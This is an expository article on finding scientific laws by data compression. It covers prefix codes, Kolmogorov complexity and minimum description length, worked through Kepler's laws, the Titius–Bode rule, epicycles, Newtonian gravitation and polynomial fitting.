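# Finding laws in data by compression, and the limits of compression as a method of induction

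## Codes, probabilities and shortest programs

Induction by compression is the proposal that one can find the laws behind a set of measurements by looking for the shortest description of the measurements. Data that follow a law allow a shorter description than data that follow none, because the description can state the law and omit what it implies. The proposal relies on the converse, that the shortest description should reveal the law.

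The standard example comes from planetary astronomy. In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over many years, and Johannes Kepler drew three laws of planetary motion from those records. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that a few "orbital elements", such as the size of an orbit and its departure from a circle, can replace a thick book of coordinates, because the laws generate the rest of the path. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of description length, describes Kepler's laws as "summarizing and compressing" Brahe's data in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), a paper that goes back to a 1984 workshop. More generally, he says, any legitimate regularity in a string of symbols gives a shorter code for it, so a machine that searches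 for regularities has a clear criterion of success. He thought this an adequate basis for mechanizing induction. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) objects that treating laws as a compact way of storing facts removes their objectivity.

The claim that regular data have short descriptions is close to a theorem. It is much less certain that a short description reveals the process that produced the data. Both claims require an exact measure of description length.

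### Codes and the scarcity of short codewords

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. A code assigns each possible outcome a string of bits, called a codeword. The description length of some data, or of a hypothesis, is the number of bits needed to write it in a stated code. A code is lossless if no two outcomes share a codeword, so that a reader can always recover the outcome exactly. For example, a table of planetary positions compressed losslessly can be recovered to the last decimal, including its measurement errors.

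A code can give each symbol its own codeword and still make messages of several symbols ambiguous. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two codes for the letters a, b and c. The first uses 0, 10 and 11; the second uses 0, 10 and 01. Under the second code, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca", because the codeword for a is also the beginning of the codeword for c. A prefix code avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader always knows where each one ends. This restriction does not require longer codewords, since for every code with unambiguous messages there is a prefix code with the same codeword lengths.

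In a prefix code, short codewords are scarce. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for outcome x, the Kraft inequality states that

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. To see why, flip a fair coin again and again and write the results as bits. The chance that the sequence starts with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). No sequence can start with two different codewords, so these chances belong to mutually exclusive events and cannot add up to more than 1. The converse also holds, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state: for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix code with those lengths exists. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) gives a small case. Sixteen outcomes cannot all have codewords shorter than four bits, because even at three bits each the sum would be 16 × 1/8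 = 2.

### Why better prediction means a shorter code

A total of 1 divided among outcomes is mathematically a probability distribution. Given any probabilities P(x), one can assign each outcome a codeword whose length L(x) is −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. Then 2^(−L(x)) never exceeds P(x), so these quantities sum to at most 1 and a prefix code with these lengths exists. Conversely, one can treat the quantities 2^(−L(x)) of any prefix code as probabilities. For example, four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that treats the four alike. Rounding adds at most one bit per codeword, and at most one bit in total if a long sequence is encoded as a single outcome, so researchers usually ignore it and allow fractional code lengths.

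The same rule applies to forecasting. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence before seeing which one occurs. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities assigned to the symbols that occurred, and its code length is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Halving the probability assigned to a symbol that occurs adds one bit to the code length.

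Grünwald works with a sequence of 10,000 bits that contains about four times as many 0s as 1s. Let it have exactly 2,000 1s. A forecaster who gives each 1 the probability 1/5 pays log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits, for every 1 and only 0.322 bits for every 0. The total is about 7,220 bits, a saving of 2,780. Other forecasts of the same sequence do worse:

| Probability given to a 1 | Code length of the sequence |
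|---|---|
| 1/5 | 7,220 bits |
| 1/3 | 7,850 bits |
| 1/2 | 10,000 bits |
| 4/5 | 19,220 bits |

The confident and wrong forecast in the last row produces a description almost twice as long as the data. The table illustrates a general result called the information inequality. If data really come from a distribution P, the code built on P has a shorter expected length than any other code. For long runs of independent tosses, and for many other sources, the actual length per symbol is close to the expected one. So if the true distribution is among a few candidates, choosing the shortest code will identify it, given enough data.

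Grünwald cautions that using a code does not mean assuming that the corresponding distribution generated the data, and perhaps no distribution did. Nor does the length of 7,220 bits identify the process that produced the data. A biased coin would give roughly that length, and so would a machine that prints a 1 at every fifth place and 0s in between, because this code takes account only of how many 1s there are.

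### Why a large saving is evidence of structure

Most strings do not compress at all, whatever the code. If a prefix code covers all 2^n strings of n bits, any string it shortens by k bits or more has a codeword of at most n − k bits. Each such codeword adds at least 2^(−(n−k)) to a sum that the Kraft inequality limits to 1, so there can be at most 2^(n−k) of these strings, or one in 2^k. The share is in fact below one in 2^k, because the remaining strings need codewords too. For a saving of 20 bits, it is less than one in a million.

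A saving is therefore evidence about how the data were produced. If fair coin flips had produced them, all strings would be equally probable, and the chance of saving k bits or more would be below 2^(−k). The sequence with 2,000 1s saves 2,780 bits, so we can reject the fair coin. But the argument rules out only the fair coin. It shows that the data belong to a very small set of strings, but not which of the many processes that could produce such a string was at work.

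It also depends on when the code was chosen. After seeing the data, anyone can design a code in which the observed sequence has the codeword 1 and so takes one bit. Grünwald's bound holds for a code fixed beforehand. A milder form of the same mistake is to try many codes and report the best. Naming one code out of 1,024 takes ten bits, which should be subtracted from the saving.

A failure to compress data does not show that the data lack structure. Solomonoff remarks that we can never know that a sequence is random, only that we have looked for regularities and found none, and that another ten minutes of searching might reveal one.

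*Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge* (2026) ranked 252 relations by compression ratio. An automated science agent had found the relations in data, and all of them had already passed its tests of prediction. All eight relations with a ratio above 1.5 were established laws or exact identities between measurements. The probability of a random ranking placing only laws or identities in the top eight is about 4 in a trillion. The vis-viva equation for Mercury, which links a planet's speed to its distance from the Sun, ranked first at 4.62. The Gutenberg–Richter relation, a statistical law about how often earthquakes of a given size occur, reached only 1.24. The relations were labelled before they were ranked, which makes the agreement more impressive. But the labels reflect what physicists already count as a law, and the ranking depends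 on the instruments as well as on nature, so a strict law with noisy measurements would score low until the measurements improved.

### The shortest program

A code based only on the proportion of 1s misses most kinds of regularity. For example, 0001 repeated 2,500 times is a string of 10,000 bits, a quarter of which are 1s. A code that uses only this proportion needs about 8,110 bits for the string, but a loop that prints "0001" 2,500 times takes fewer than fifty characters, or under 400 bits.

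The most general code is a programming language, in which any program that prints the data and then halts is a description of the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program, and the one fixed here is called the reference machine. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In the usual version, each program marks its own end, so the programs form a prefix code and the counting argument applies to K as well.

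*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) includes the typical case of a string that repeats a pattern such as 0001. Such a string has very low complexity. As it grows, only the number of repetitions in the program changes, and writing that number takes only about log₂ n bits for a string of length n.

A short program can compute every digit of π, so describing the first n digits takes only a fixed number of bits for the program plus about log₂ n bits to state where to stop. Yet the digits look random, and a code based on the frequency of each digit would save almost nothing.

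A sequence of n fair coin flips usually has no description much shorter than n bits. A program can always contain the whole string and print it, and marking the end of the string takes about 2 log₂ n extra bits, fewer than 30 for a string of 10,000. By the counting argument, very few sequences have a noticeably shorter program. A typical sequence from the biased coin lies in between, at about 0.72n bits.

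All these lengths depend on the reference machine, but only within limits. Let K₁ and K₂ be the complexities relative to two universal languages. The invariance theorem states that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where the constant c depends on the two languages and not on x. The proof takes one step: a compiler written in the first language can translate any program from the second, so the shortest program in the second language, with the compiler in front of it, is a valid program in the first. The extra cost is the length of the compiler, and the same holds with the languages exchanged. For long data c becomes negligible, while for short data it can swamp the differences that matter. A further limit is that no program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice one has to settle for descriptions that are short without knowing whether they are the shortest.

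K(x) measures the information in one string, whereas the older theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures the average information from a source. If a source emits outcomes with probabilities p, its entropy is the sum of p log₂(1/p), and the best prefix code for it has an average length between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. For the coin with bias 1/5, the entropy is 0.72 bits per toss. The two measures can differ greatly. A source that emits only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a string of enormous complexity. Conversely, a code built for a fair coin uses 10,000 bits to encode 10,000 zeros, as it does for any other sequence of that length, but a very short program can print the zeros. Kolmogorov thought that the probabilistic measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel.

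For a computable source, the expected Kolmogorov complexity is roughly the entropy. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call the theories behind the two measures "related, but not interchangeable". Kolmogorov complexity is attractive for finding laws of nature because it applies to a single body of data, such as Brahe's tables, and Kepler did not have the probabilities of a source that produces such tables.

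### Compressing, predicting, identifying

These tools can serve three aims: compressing the data in hand, predicting new data, and identifying the generating process, which is the mechanism in the world or the program in a simulation that produced the data. These aims are easy to confuse because success at one often brings success at another.

A regularity that compresses a finite string helps predict what comes next only if it continues. A close fit to past data does not guarantee that it will. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a polynomial that passes through every one of n noisy points but most likely does not help predict the next one. How far compression accounts for good prediction is still an open question for large neural networks, which can memorize their training data and yet do well on new examples. Yang, Shi and colleagues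 (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, encoded the labels of training images in successive blocks, each with a network trained only on the earlier blocks, and counted how many more bits this took than encoding them with the fully trained network. On two standard image collections, this excess had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' generalization error.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives an example in which the most probable hypothesis does not give the best prediction. A coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far makes the first value twice as probable as the second. The best guess at the coin's bias is therefore 1/3, but a bet on the next toss should use the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is neither of the possible biases. Vitányi and Li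 nevertheless argue that compression is almost always the best strategy for both identifying the hypothesis and predicting new data, under conditions on how the data and the hypotheses relate.

A rule can also do well at the first two aims and fail at the third. Li and Vitanyi retell a story by the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a girl named Emma who eats her first bananas on her first train journey. The train enters a tunnel at her first bite, comes out at her second, and so on all the way to Pittsburgh. Emma concludes that every odd bite makes you blind and every even bite restores your sight. The rule is short, fits everything she saw, and would have predicted the effect of each bite until the bananas ran out, but eating one on the station platform would have refuted it.

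## Planetary orbits written as shorter descriptions

Kepler's third law is a good test case because the table it compresses is small enough to count by hand. The law links a planet's period T, the time it takes to orbit the Sun once, to its distance a (half the long diameter of its orbit). With T in years and a in astronomical units (AU, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the law is T² = a³, or T = a^(3/2). The distances and periods below come from Princeton University's *Sol Planetary System Data*.

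| Planet | Distance a (AU) | Period T (years) | a^(3/2) | Error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 0.2408 | 0.00% |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 0.6152 | 0.00% |
| Earth | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.00% |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 1.8808 | 1.8808 | 0.00% |
| Jupiter | 5.2029 | 11.863 | 11.868 | 0.04% |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 29.452 | 0.02% |
| Uranus | 19.189 | 84.017 | 84.058 | 0.05% |
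| Neptune | 30.070 | 164.79 | 164.89 | 0.06% |

Suppose we want each period to one part in a thousand. Finer precision would mean little, since the University of Northern Iowa gives 29.461 years for Saturn, which differs by 0.05% from the value used here. Neptune's period is 684 times Mercury's, so a list of periods running from Mercury's to Neptune's, each 0.1% longer than the one before, has about ln(684)/0.001 = 6,530 entries. Identifying one entry takes log₂ 6,530 = 12.7 bits, so the eight periods take about 101 bits.

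Suppose the reader already has the distances. The formula for T needs five symbols: "power", "a", "divide", "3" and "2", written with each operation before the things it operates on so that no brackets are needed. With a list of 8 to 16 permitted symbols, each symbol takes 3 or 4 bits, and the formula takes 15 to 20. The law's predictions are off by up to 0.06%, so they sometimes fall one step away from the right one. We can correct this with a codeword for each planet, 0 for "right step" and 10 or 11 for "one up" or "one down", which adds 8 to 16 bits. The total is 23 to 36 bits instead of 101.

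Two deductions from the saving are fair. Earth's period equals 1 only because of the choice of units, so it should not count as a success. The choice of distance is also part of the hypothesis, because in an ellipse one could use the smallest distance from the Sun, the largest or some average. Strassler (2022), in *Breakthrough! Do-it-Yourself Astronomy Pays Off*, gives this as one reason why Kepler needed more than ten years after finding the ellipse to find the third law. Picking one distance out of eight candidates takes 3 bits. After both deductions, the saving is still more than 50 bits. By the counting argument, periods scattered at random along the ladder would allow a saving that large less than once in 10^15 tries.

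The formula stays the same length however many bodies the table lists. Princeton University counts 939,417 known bodies in and around the main asteroid belt, between 1.78 and 3.70 AU. Each period takes about 10 bits over that narrower range, so in a table of both distances and periods, the same five symbols replace more than nine million bits of periods.

### A rule for the distances

The third law does not explain why the planets have the distances they do, and encoding the eight distances by the same method takes another 97 bits. Kepler tried to explain the distances before he found the law. In an interview excerpted in New Savanna's *Terence Tao talks with Dwarkesh Patel about Kepler discovering his 3 laws* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that Kepler nested the five Platonic solids between the spheres of the six planets then known, wanted Brahe's data to confirm the scheme,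 and found that it was off by about 10%.

Johann Titius published a better rule for the distances in 1766, and Johann Bode repeated it six years later, as *On Bode's law* recounts. In astronomical units, the rule is a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n.

| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Observed (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3.3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3.2% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
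| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5.0% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.766 | +1.2% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | −0.1% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.537 | +4.9% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.189 | +2.1% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.070 | +29% |

Titius knew of six planets, from Mercury to Saturn. Their distances span a factor of 24.6, whose natural logarithm is 3.2. His rule predicts each distance to within about 5% either way, which is a window 0.1 wide on the logarithmic scale. The range holds 32 such windows, so identifying the right one saves 5 bits per planet, or 30 bits for all six.

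The description must also include the rule itself. In tenths of an AU, the rule is 4 + 3 × 2^n, which is seven symbols, or 21 to 28 bits at the 3 to 4 bits per symbol used for Kepler's law. Mercury needs another 3 or 4 bits as an exception, because the next step down from Venus is n = −1, which would put it at 0.55 AU. Specifying the empty place after Mars takes about 3 more, since it could have been in any of five gaps. The total is 27 to 35 bits, so the rule saved at most 3 bits overall and may have added 5. Even these figures overstate its advantage, because the rule takes the planets in order outward from the Sun, and a plain list in the same order could save log₂ 720, or 9.5 bits, without any rule.

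More precise measurements increase the saving from Kepler's law, because more precise distances give more precise periods, at least down to errors of a few hundredths of a percent. The saving from the Titius–Bode rule stays at about 5 bits per planet, because the description still has to include the rule's 5% error in full.

The rule became famous for its predictions. Uranus was found 2% from the next distance in the series, and Ceres 1% from the unfilled distance between Mars and Jupiter. If Ceres could have been anywhere between those two planets, predicting its distance to within 5% saved about 3.6 bits. If Uranus could have been anywhere between Saturn's distance and four times that, the same accuracy saved about 3.8 bits. These savings count in full because Titius had fixed the formula before either body was discovered. But they total only about seven bits, and Neptune was later found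 at 30.1 AU, not the predicted 38.8. All three bodies fit Kepler's third law, which gives Ceres its observed period of 4.600 years.

Statisticians later debated the rule using likelihood ratios, whose logarithms are differences in code length. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) reviews the dispute. I. J. Good found a ratio between 300 and 700 in favour of the rule, or 8 to 9.5 bits, after applying a guessed penalty for leaving out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. Bradley Efron compared the rule with a different alternative, in which the gaps between planets grow with distance, and got a ratio of 8 to 5, or less than one bit. Most of Good's evidence was therefore against the particular kind of randomness he had assumed.

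Hayes and Tremaine then generated thousands of random planetary systems and threw out those whose planets lay too close together to be stable. The survivors fitted a rule of the form a + b × c^n about as well as the Solar System does, because if each planet keeps a zone clear in proportion to its distance from the star, the distances of tightly packed planets form a geometric progression. The Solar System did better than the random systems only when the fit allowed one gap and up to three ignored planets, exceptions that astronomers had originally devised for the Solar System. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) instead treats the rule as a real property of planetary systems that still lacks an accepted explanation. At least 6 of its 32 single-star systems fit an exponential spacing with R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). I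 think both papers can be right, because regular spacing may well be real without the constants 0.4, 0.3 and 2 having any physical meaning.

### Kepler, Mars and the eight arcminutes

Finding the shape of an orbit was harder than relating two columns of numbers, because Brahe had recorded only directions in the sky, seen from a moving Earth. In a passage quoted in Wisdom Homeschooling's *Brahe and Kepler*, Kepler reports that the existing tables misplaced Mars by almost five degrees in 1593. Brahe's observations were accurate to within two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree, according to *Demonstrating the Elliptical Orbit of Mars using Naked Eye Data* (2016).

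Kepler worked on Mars from 1601 to 1605 and published the result in 1609 as *Astronomia nova*. The book reads like a diary of the research, but according to the lecture notes in Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), his manuscripts show that the research took a different path. The account below follows the order of the book's argument.

Kepler began with a circle in the style of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. The Sun is to one side of the centre, and on the other side is a point called the equant, from which the planet appears to move at a constant rate. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) lists the model's four constants besides the size and period of the orbit: the distances of the Sun and the equant from the centre, the direction of the planet's farthest point, and a date on which the planet is there. Kepler set these constants from four oppositions,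 moments when the Earth is directly between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars lies in the same direction from both. He had to use trial and error, and told his readers he had gone through the procedure at least seventy times. The resulting model matched all twelve oppositions in his table to within two arcminutes, which was as accurate as the data.

Kepler's model still put the Sun too far from the centre of Mars's orbit. The apparent height of Mars above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit depends on how far away it is, so Kepler could use it to check distances. The check put the Sun between 0.080 and 0.099 of a radius from the centre, compared with 0.113 in his model. When he moved the centre to halfway between the Sun and the equant, which gave 0.093, the distances came out about right, but the directions were now off by up to eight arcminutes.

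Ptolemy had not claimed an accuracy better than ten arcminutes, so he could have accepted a discrepancy of eight arcminutes. Kepler rejected it because he trusted Brahe's observations. He wrote that these eight minutes "will have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy" (translation from Kepler's Discovery, *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*).

If measurement errors follow a bell curve with typical size s, then a residual of r (what is left of a measurement after subtracting the prediction) takes 0.72 × (r/s)² more bits to encode than a residual of zero. With Brahe's s of 2 arcminutes, a residual of 8 arcminutes adds 11.5 bits per observation. With Ptolemy's s of 10 arcminutes, the same residual adds less than half a bit, so the circle that described his data well was a poor description of Brahe's.

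Distances also showed that the orbit had to be narrower than a circle. *Kepler's Discovery* reports that a circle put Mars 0.2% to 0.5% too far from the Sun at three points on the orbit. Kepler tried an oval, which was too narrow. The Victorian historian William Whewell says that the circle and the oval were each wrong by about eight minutes of arc, in opposite directions, and that Kepler then chose the ellipse exactly between them. When he combined the ellipse with the rule that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, it matched both the directions and the distances.

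Modern formulas explain the size of the error. Let e be the eccentricity, the distance from the Sun to the centre divided by half the long diameter, and let ℓ be an angle that grows steadily with time. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, gives the planet's direction from the Sun as

ellipse: ℓ − 2e sin ℓ + (5/4)e² sin 2ℓ

circle with its centre halfway between the Sun and the equant: ℓ − 2e sin ℓ + e² sin 2ℓ

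up to terms of order e³. The difference is (e²/4) sin 2ℓ. For Mars e is 0.093, so the difference reaches about 7.4 arcminutes, at the four points halfway between the axes of the orbit. Both models have five constants (size, eccentricity, direction of the long axis, period and a starting date), so the ellipse gains its accuracy without any extra numbers.

### Why epicycles can fit anything

The traditional way to repair a circular model was to add epicycles, circles whose centres ride on other circles. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning From Data to Mars and Beyond with AI Feynman*, note that Copernicus used a main circle with two epicycles for Mars. Gallavotti shows that this method is the same thing as a Fourier series. If we write a position in the plane as a complex number z, steady motion on a circle of radius ρ is ρe^(iΩt), where Ω is the speed of rotation,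 and a planet on several epicycles moves as

z(t) = ρ₁e^(iΩ₁t) + ρ₂e^(iΩ₂t) + ρ₃e^(iΩ₃t) + …

By Fourier's theorem, any smooth motion around a closed path is a sum of circular motions whose speeds are whole multiples of one basic speed. The radii soon become tiny, so a finite number of circles can match the path as closely as we like, whether it is an ellipse, a figure of eight or the outline of a horse. The fact that epicycles fit a planet's path is therefore no evidence for epicycles, though a good fit with very few of them would be informative.

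According to Gallavotti, Mars needs two epicycles if errors of order e² are acceptable, and two more to reduce the error to order e³. I calculated the series for Mars and got epicycles with radii of 0.14, 0.047, 0.0033 and 0.0011 times that of the main circle. The first two leave an error in direction of about 7.4 arcminutes, the same as the equant model. All four reduce it to less than one arcminute, which is within the accuracy of Brahe's observations.

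The five circles need eleven numbers (a radius and a starting angle for each, plus a common period), while the ellipse needs five. The difference in bits is smaller than these counts suggest, because smaller circles need less precise values. To place the planet within two arcminutes, the four epicycles need roughly 17, 14, 7 and 3 bits. The ellipse replaces them with one eccentricity and one direction, which together take about 17 bits, saving around 24. The saving grows with better data, because each elevenfold gain in accuracy requires two more epicycles, while the ellipse needs only more digits in its existing constants.

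An elliptical orbit is a sum of infinitely many circular motions, so Gallavotti objects to the usual story that Kepler abolished epicycles. In his view, Kepler recognized that his predecessors had been building the Fourier series of an ellipse, coefficient by coefficient. In terms of description length, Kepler found a short rule that generates all the coefficients.

### What Newton's law adds

Under Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. For one planet and the Sun, all three of Kepler's laws follow from it. Replacing three laws with one saves a few dozen bits at most, and it does not reduce how many numbers each planet needs. Kepler's description takes six numbers (the size and shape of the ellipse, three angles to orient it in space,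 and the planet's place on it at some date). Newton's takes six (three coordinates of position and three of velocity) plus the planet's mass.

The saving comes from using the same masses repeatedly. Jupiter's moons also obey Kepler's third law, as Strassler mentions, but with a different constant, which is one more number to measure under Kepler's laws but is Jupiter's mass in Newton's theory. The moon Io orbits at 421,700 kilometres in 1.769 days. In AU and years, a³/T² is 0.00095, so Jupiter has 0.00095 of the Sun's mass. Newton's version of the third law, T² = a³/(1 + m), where m is the planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's, then makes Jupiter's period 0.048% shorter than Kepler's formula does. The table at the start of this section has it 0.04% shorter, so the mass calculated from Io's orbit explains most of the residual in Jupiter's period.

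Newton's theory similarly shortens the description of the Moon's motion. The point where the Moon is farthest from the Earth moves around the Earth once in about 9 years, and the Moon's tilted orbital plane rotates once in 18.7 years. Kepler had to add such motions to his ellipse by hand, with epicycles, but they can be computed from Newton's theory. The theory also covers comets. Princeton University counts more than 2,000 that take over 200 years to return or never return. A comet that never returns follows an open path instead of an ellipse, but under Newton's law that path is still determined by the same six starting numbers.

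The largest saving is in the planets' residuals, which arise because the planets pull on each other. NASA JPL's *Planetary Orbital Elements* gives the best Keplerian ellipse for each planet over 250 years, letting the ellipse change steadily with time. These ellipses match the inner planets to about 25 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but Saturn only to about 600. If we record Saturn's position to one arcsecond, correcting an error of that size takes up to 9 bits per observation. Newton's law removes nearly all of the error but requires the planets' masses, which take perhaps 100 bits in total. A few dozen observations of Saturn would be enough to save that many bits.

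Including the masses would not have shortened a description of Brahe's observations of Mars, because their effect of 25 arcseconds is far below his error of two arcminutes. Kepler's laws were therefore the shorter description of those data, even though Newton's law is closer to the truth. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) suggests that Kepler was lucky, because the data were precise enough to rule out a circle but too coarse to show the pull of the other planets, which would have misled him.

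Two centuries later, the residuals between Uranus's calculated and observed positions were large enough to be useful. Urbain Le Verrier described them with the mass and orbit of a single unseen planet instead of listing them one by one. In September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had told them to look.

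## Minimum description length: separating law from noise

Kepler treated errors of two arcminutes as noise in Brahe's observations and errors of eight as a fault in his own theory. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes such decisions by counting bits. Each hypothesis H gives a two-part code for the data D, which first states the hypothesis and then states the data with its help. The total length is

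L(H) + L(D|H),

and the principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. A complicated hypothesis makes the first part long, and a poor fit makes the second part long.

Chris Wallace and David Boulton published an early version in 1968. To have a computer sort objects into classes, they chose the classification that gave the shortest message describing the classes and then each object as a member of its class. Their approach became known as minimum message length. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) dates MDL itself to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, "Modeling by shortest data description". According to Vitányi and Li, Solomonoff's work inspired Rissanen, while Wallace's group did not know of it.

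Wallace relied on prior probabilities for the hypotheses, and Rissanen wanted to avoid them. Their approaches differ less than they seem to, because any code for hypotheses amounts to a prior in which H has probability 2^(−L(H)). Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, apply this to formulas. A formula of k symbols from a vocabulary of n takes k log₂ n bits, so sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) take the same number of bits. A physicist would expect the first far more often and could use a code that gives it a shorter description.

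### A line through ten readings

Suppose an instrument gives readings from 0 to 25.5 in steps of 0.1. There are 256 possible values, so a plain list takes 8 bits per reading. The ten readings below come from the line y = 2 + 2x, with errors of typical size 1.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4.6 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 22.8 |

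The hypotheses are polynomials. The code uses 4 bits for the degree, 5 bits for each coefficient (a whole number from −16 to 15) and 3 bits for the typical error s (a power of two from 1/4 to 32). If the errors follow a bell curve, a reading with residual r takes log₂(25s) + 0.72 × (r/s)² bits.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain list) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
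| Constant, y = 13, s = 8 | 12 | 80.2 | 92.2 |
| Line, y = 2 + 2x, s = 1 | 17 | 52.6 | 69.6 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 through every point | 84 | 0 | 84 |

The constant takes few bits to state, but its residuals take slightly more bits than the readings themselves. The polynomial of degree 9 leaves no residuals, but it needs coefficients more precise than whole numbers. Its ten coefficients have to distinguish all 256^10 possible tables, which takes 80 bits, so it only rewrites the list in another form. It also predicts badly, giving −164 at x = 11, where the line gives 24. Adding an x² term to the best-fitting line would save about 0.01 bits on the data, but the term would take 5 bits to state.

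Describing the readings with the line takes 10.4 fewer bits than listing them plainly. By the counting argument, if the readings were picked at random from the 256 values, each equally likely, a saving this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

### What a parameter costs

Five bits per coefficient was a convenient choice, but the best precision depends on the amount of data. Take the simplest case, a constant fitted to n readings with errors of size s. If the constant lies somewhere in a range R and we round it to steps of Δ, stating it takes log₂(R/Δ) bits. Rounding shifts the constant by up to Δ/2, with a mean square of Δ²/12, and this adds 0.72 × nΔ²/(12s²) bits to the data on average. Smaller steps raise the first cost and lower the second. The sum is smallest at

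Δ = s√(12/n).

At this step size, rounding adds only 0.72 bits, and stating the constant takes

log₂(R/Δ) = ½ log₂ n + log₂(R/(3.46s)).

Only the first term grows with the data. Averaging n readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so more digits of the constant become worth stating. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) gives the general rule, Δ = √(12/I), where I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. The Fisher information usually grows in proportion to n, so each fitted parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant to the description length. The ½ log₂ n term is 3.3 bits for a hundred readings and 10 for a million.

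A useless parameter still improves the fit a little by following the noise, but on average it saves only 0.72 bits, however many readings there are. A parameter that describes a real effect saves an amount proportional to n, the number of readings. Each parameter adds ½ log₂ n bits to the description, so with enough data the method excludes the useless parameter and includes the real one.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, compared two programs for symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula that fits data. Their own program, the "Bayesian machine scientist", minimizes description length. The other was PySR, a popular program that they ran with its default settings. The data were a constant, 31, plus noise, in samples of 10 to 1,000 points at four noise levels. The machine scientist always chose a constant, and PySR always chose something more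 complicated. PySR's failure came from its rule for choosing a formula, not from its search. It finds the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, then chooses the one at which accuracy improves most sharply over simpler formulas. The rule cannot select a constant, because no simpler formula exists to compare it with.

### Codes that do not state the parameters

A two-part code requires arbitrary choices about the range and rounding of each parameter. It also wastes bits, because it has a separate codeword for the same data under every hypothesis that could have produced them. Later versions of MDL use one-part codes, which have a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, such as all biased coins.

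A prequential code forecasts each observation from the earlier ones. For a coin, the forecasts can come from Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2) of being a 1 after k 1s in m tosses. The reader can calculate the same forecasts, so the code doesn't have to state the bias. For the earlier sequence of 10,000 bits with 2,000 1s, it takes 7,225.9 bits, or 6.6 more than the code built on the best bias in hindsight. The difference is almost exactly ½ log₂ 10,000, so the parameter still adds to the length even though the code does not state it. Yang and colleagues used a prequential code to encode image labels block by block. Prequential codes still require a rule for the first forecasts, and in general their length depends on the order of the data.

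The normalized maximum likelihood code avoids both problems. It starts with the highest probability that any member of the family gives each possible data set. These probabilities add up to a number C greater than 1, so dividing each by C turns them into a probability distribution. The resulting code is log₂ C bits longer than the best member's code for every data set, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. For 10,000 coin tosses, log₂ C is 7.0 bits. Laplace's rule has a slightly smaller excess on the sequence with 2,000 1s, but its excess on 10,000 zeros is 13.3 bits.

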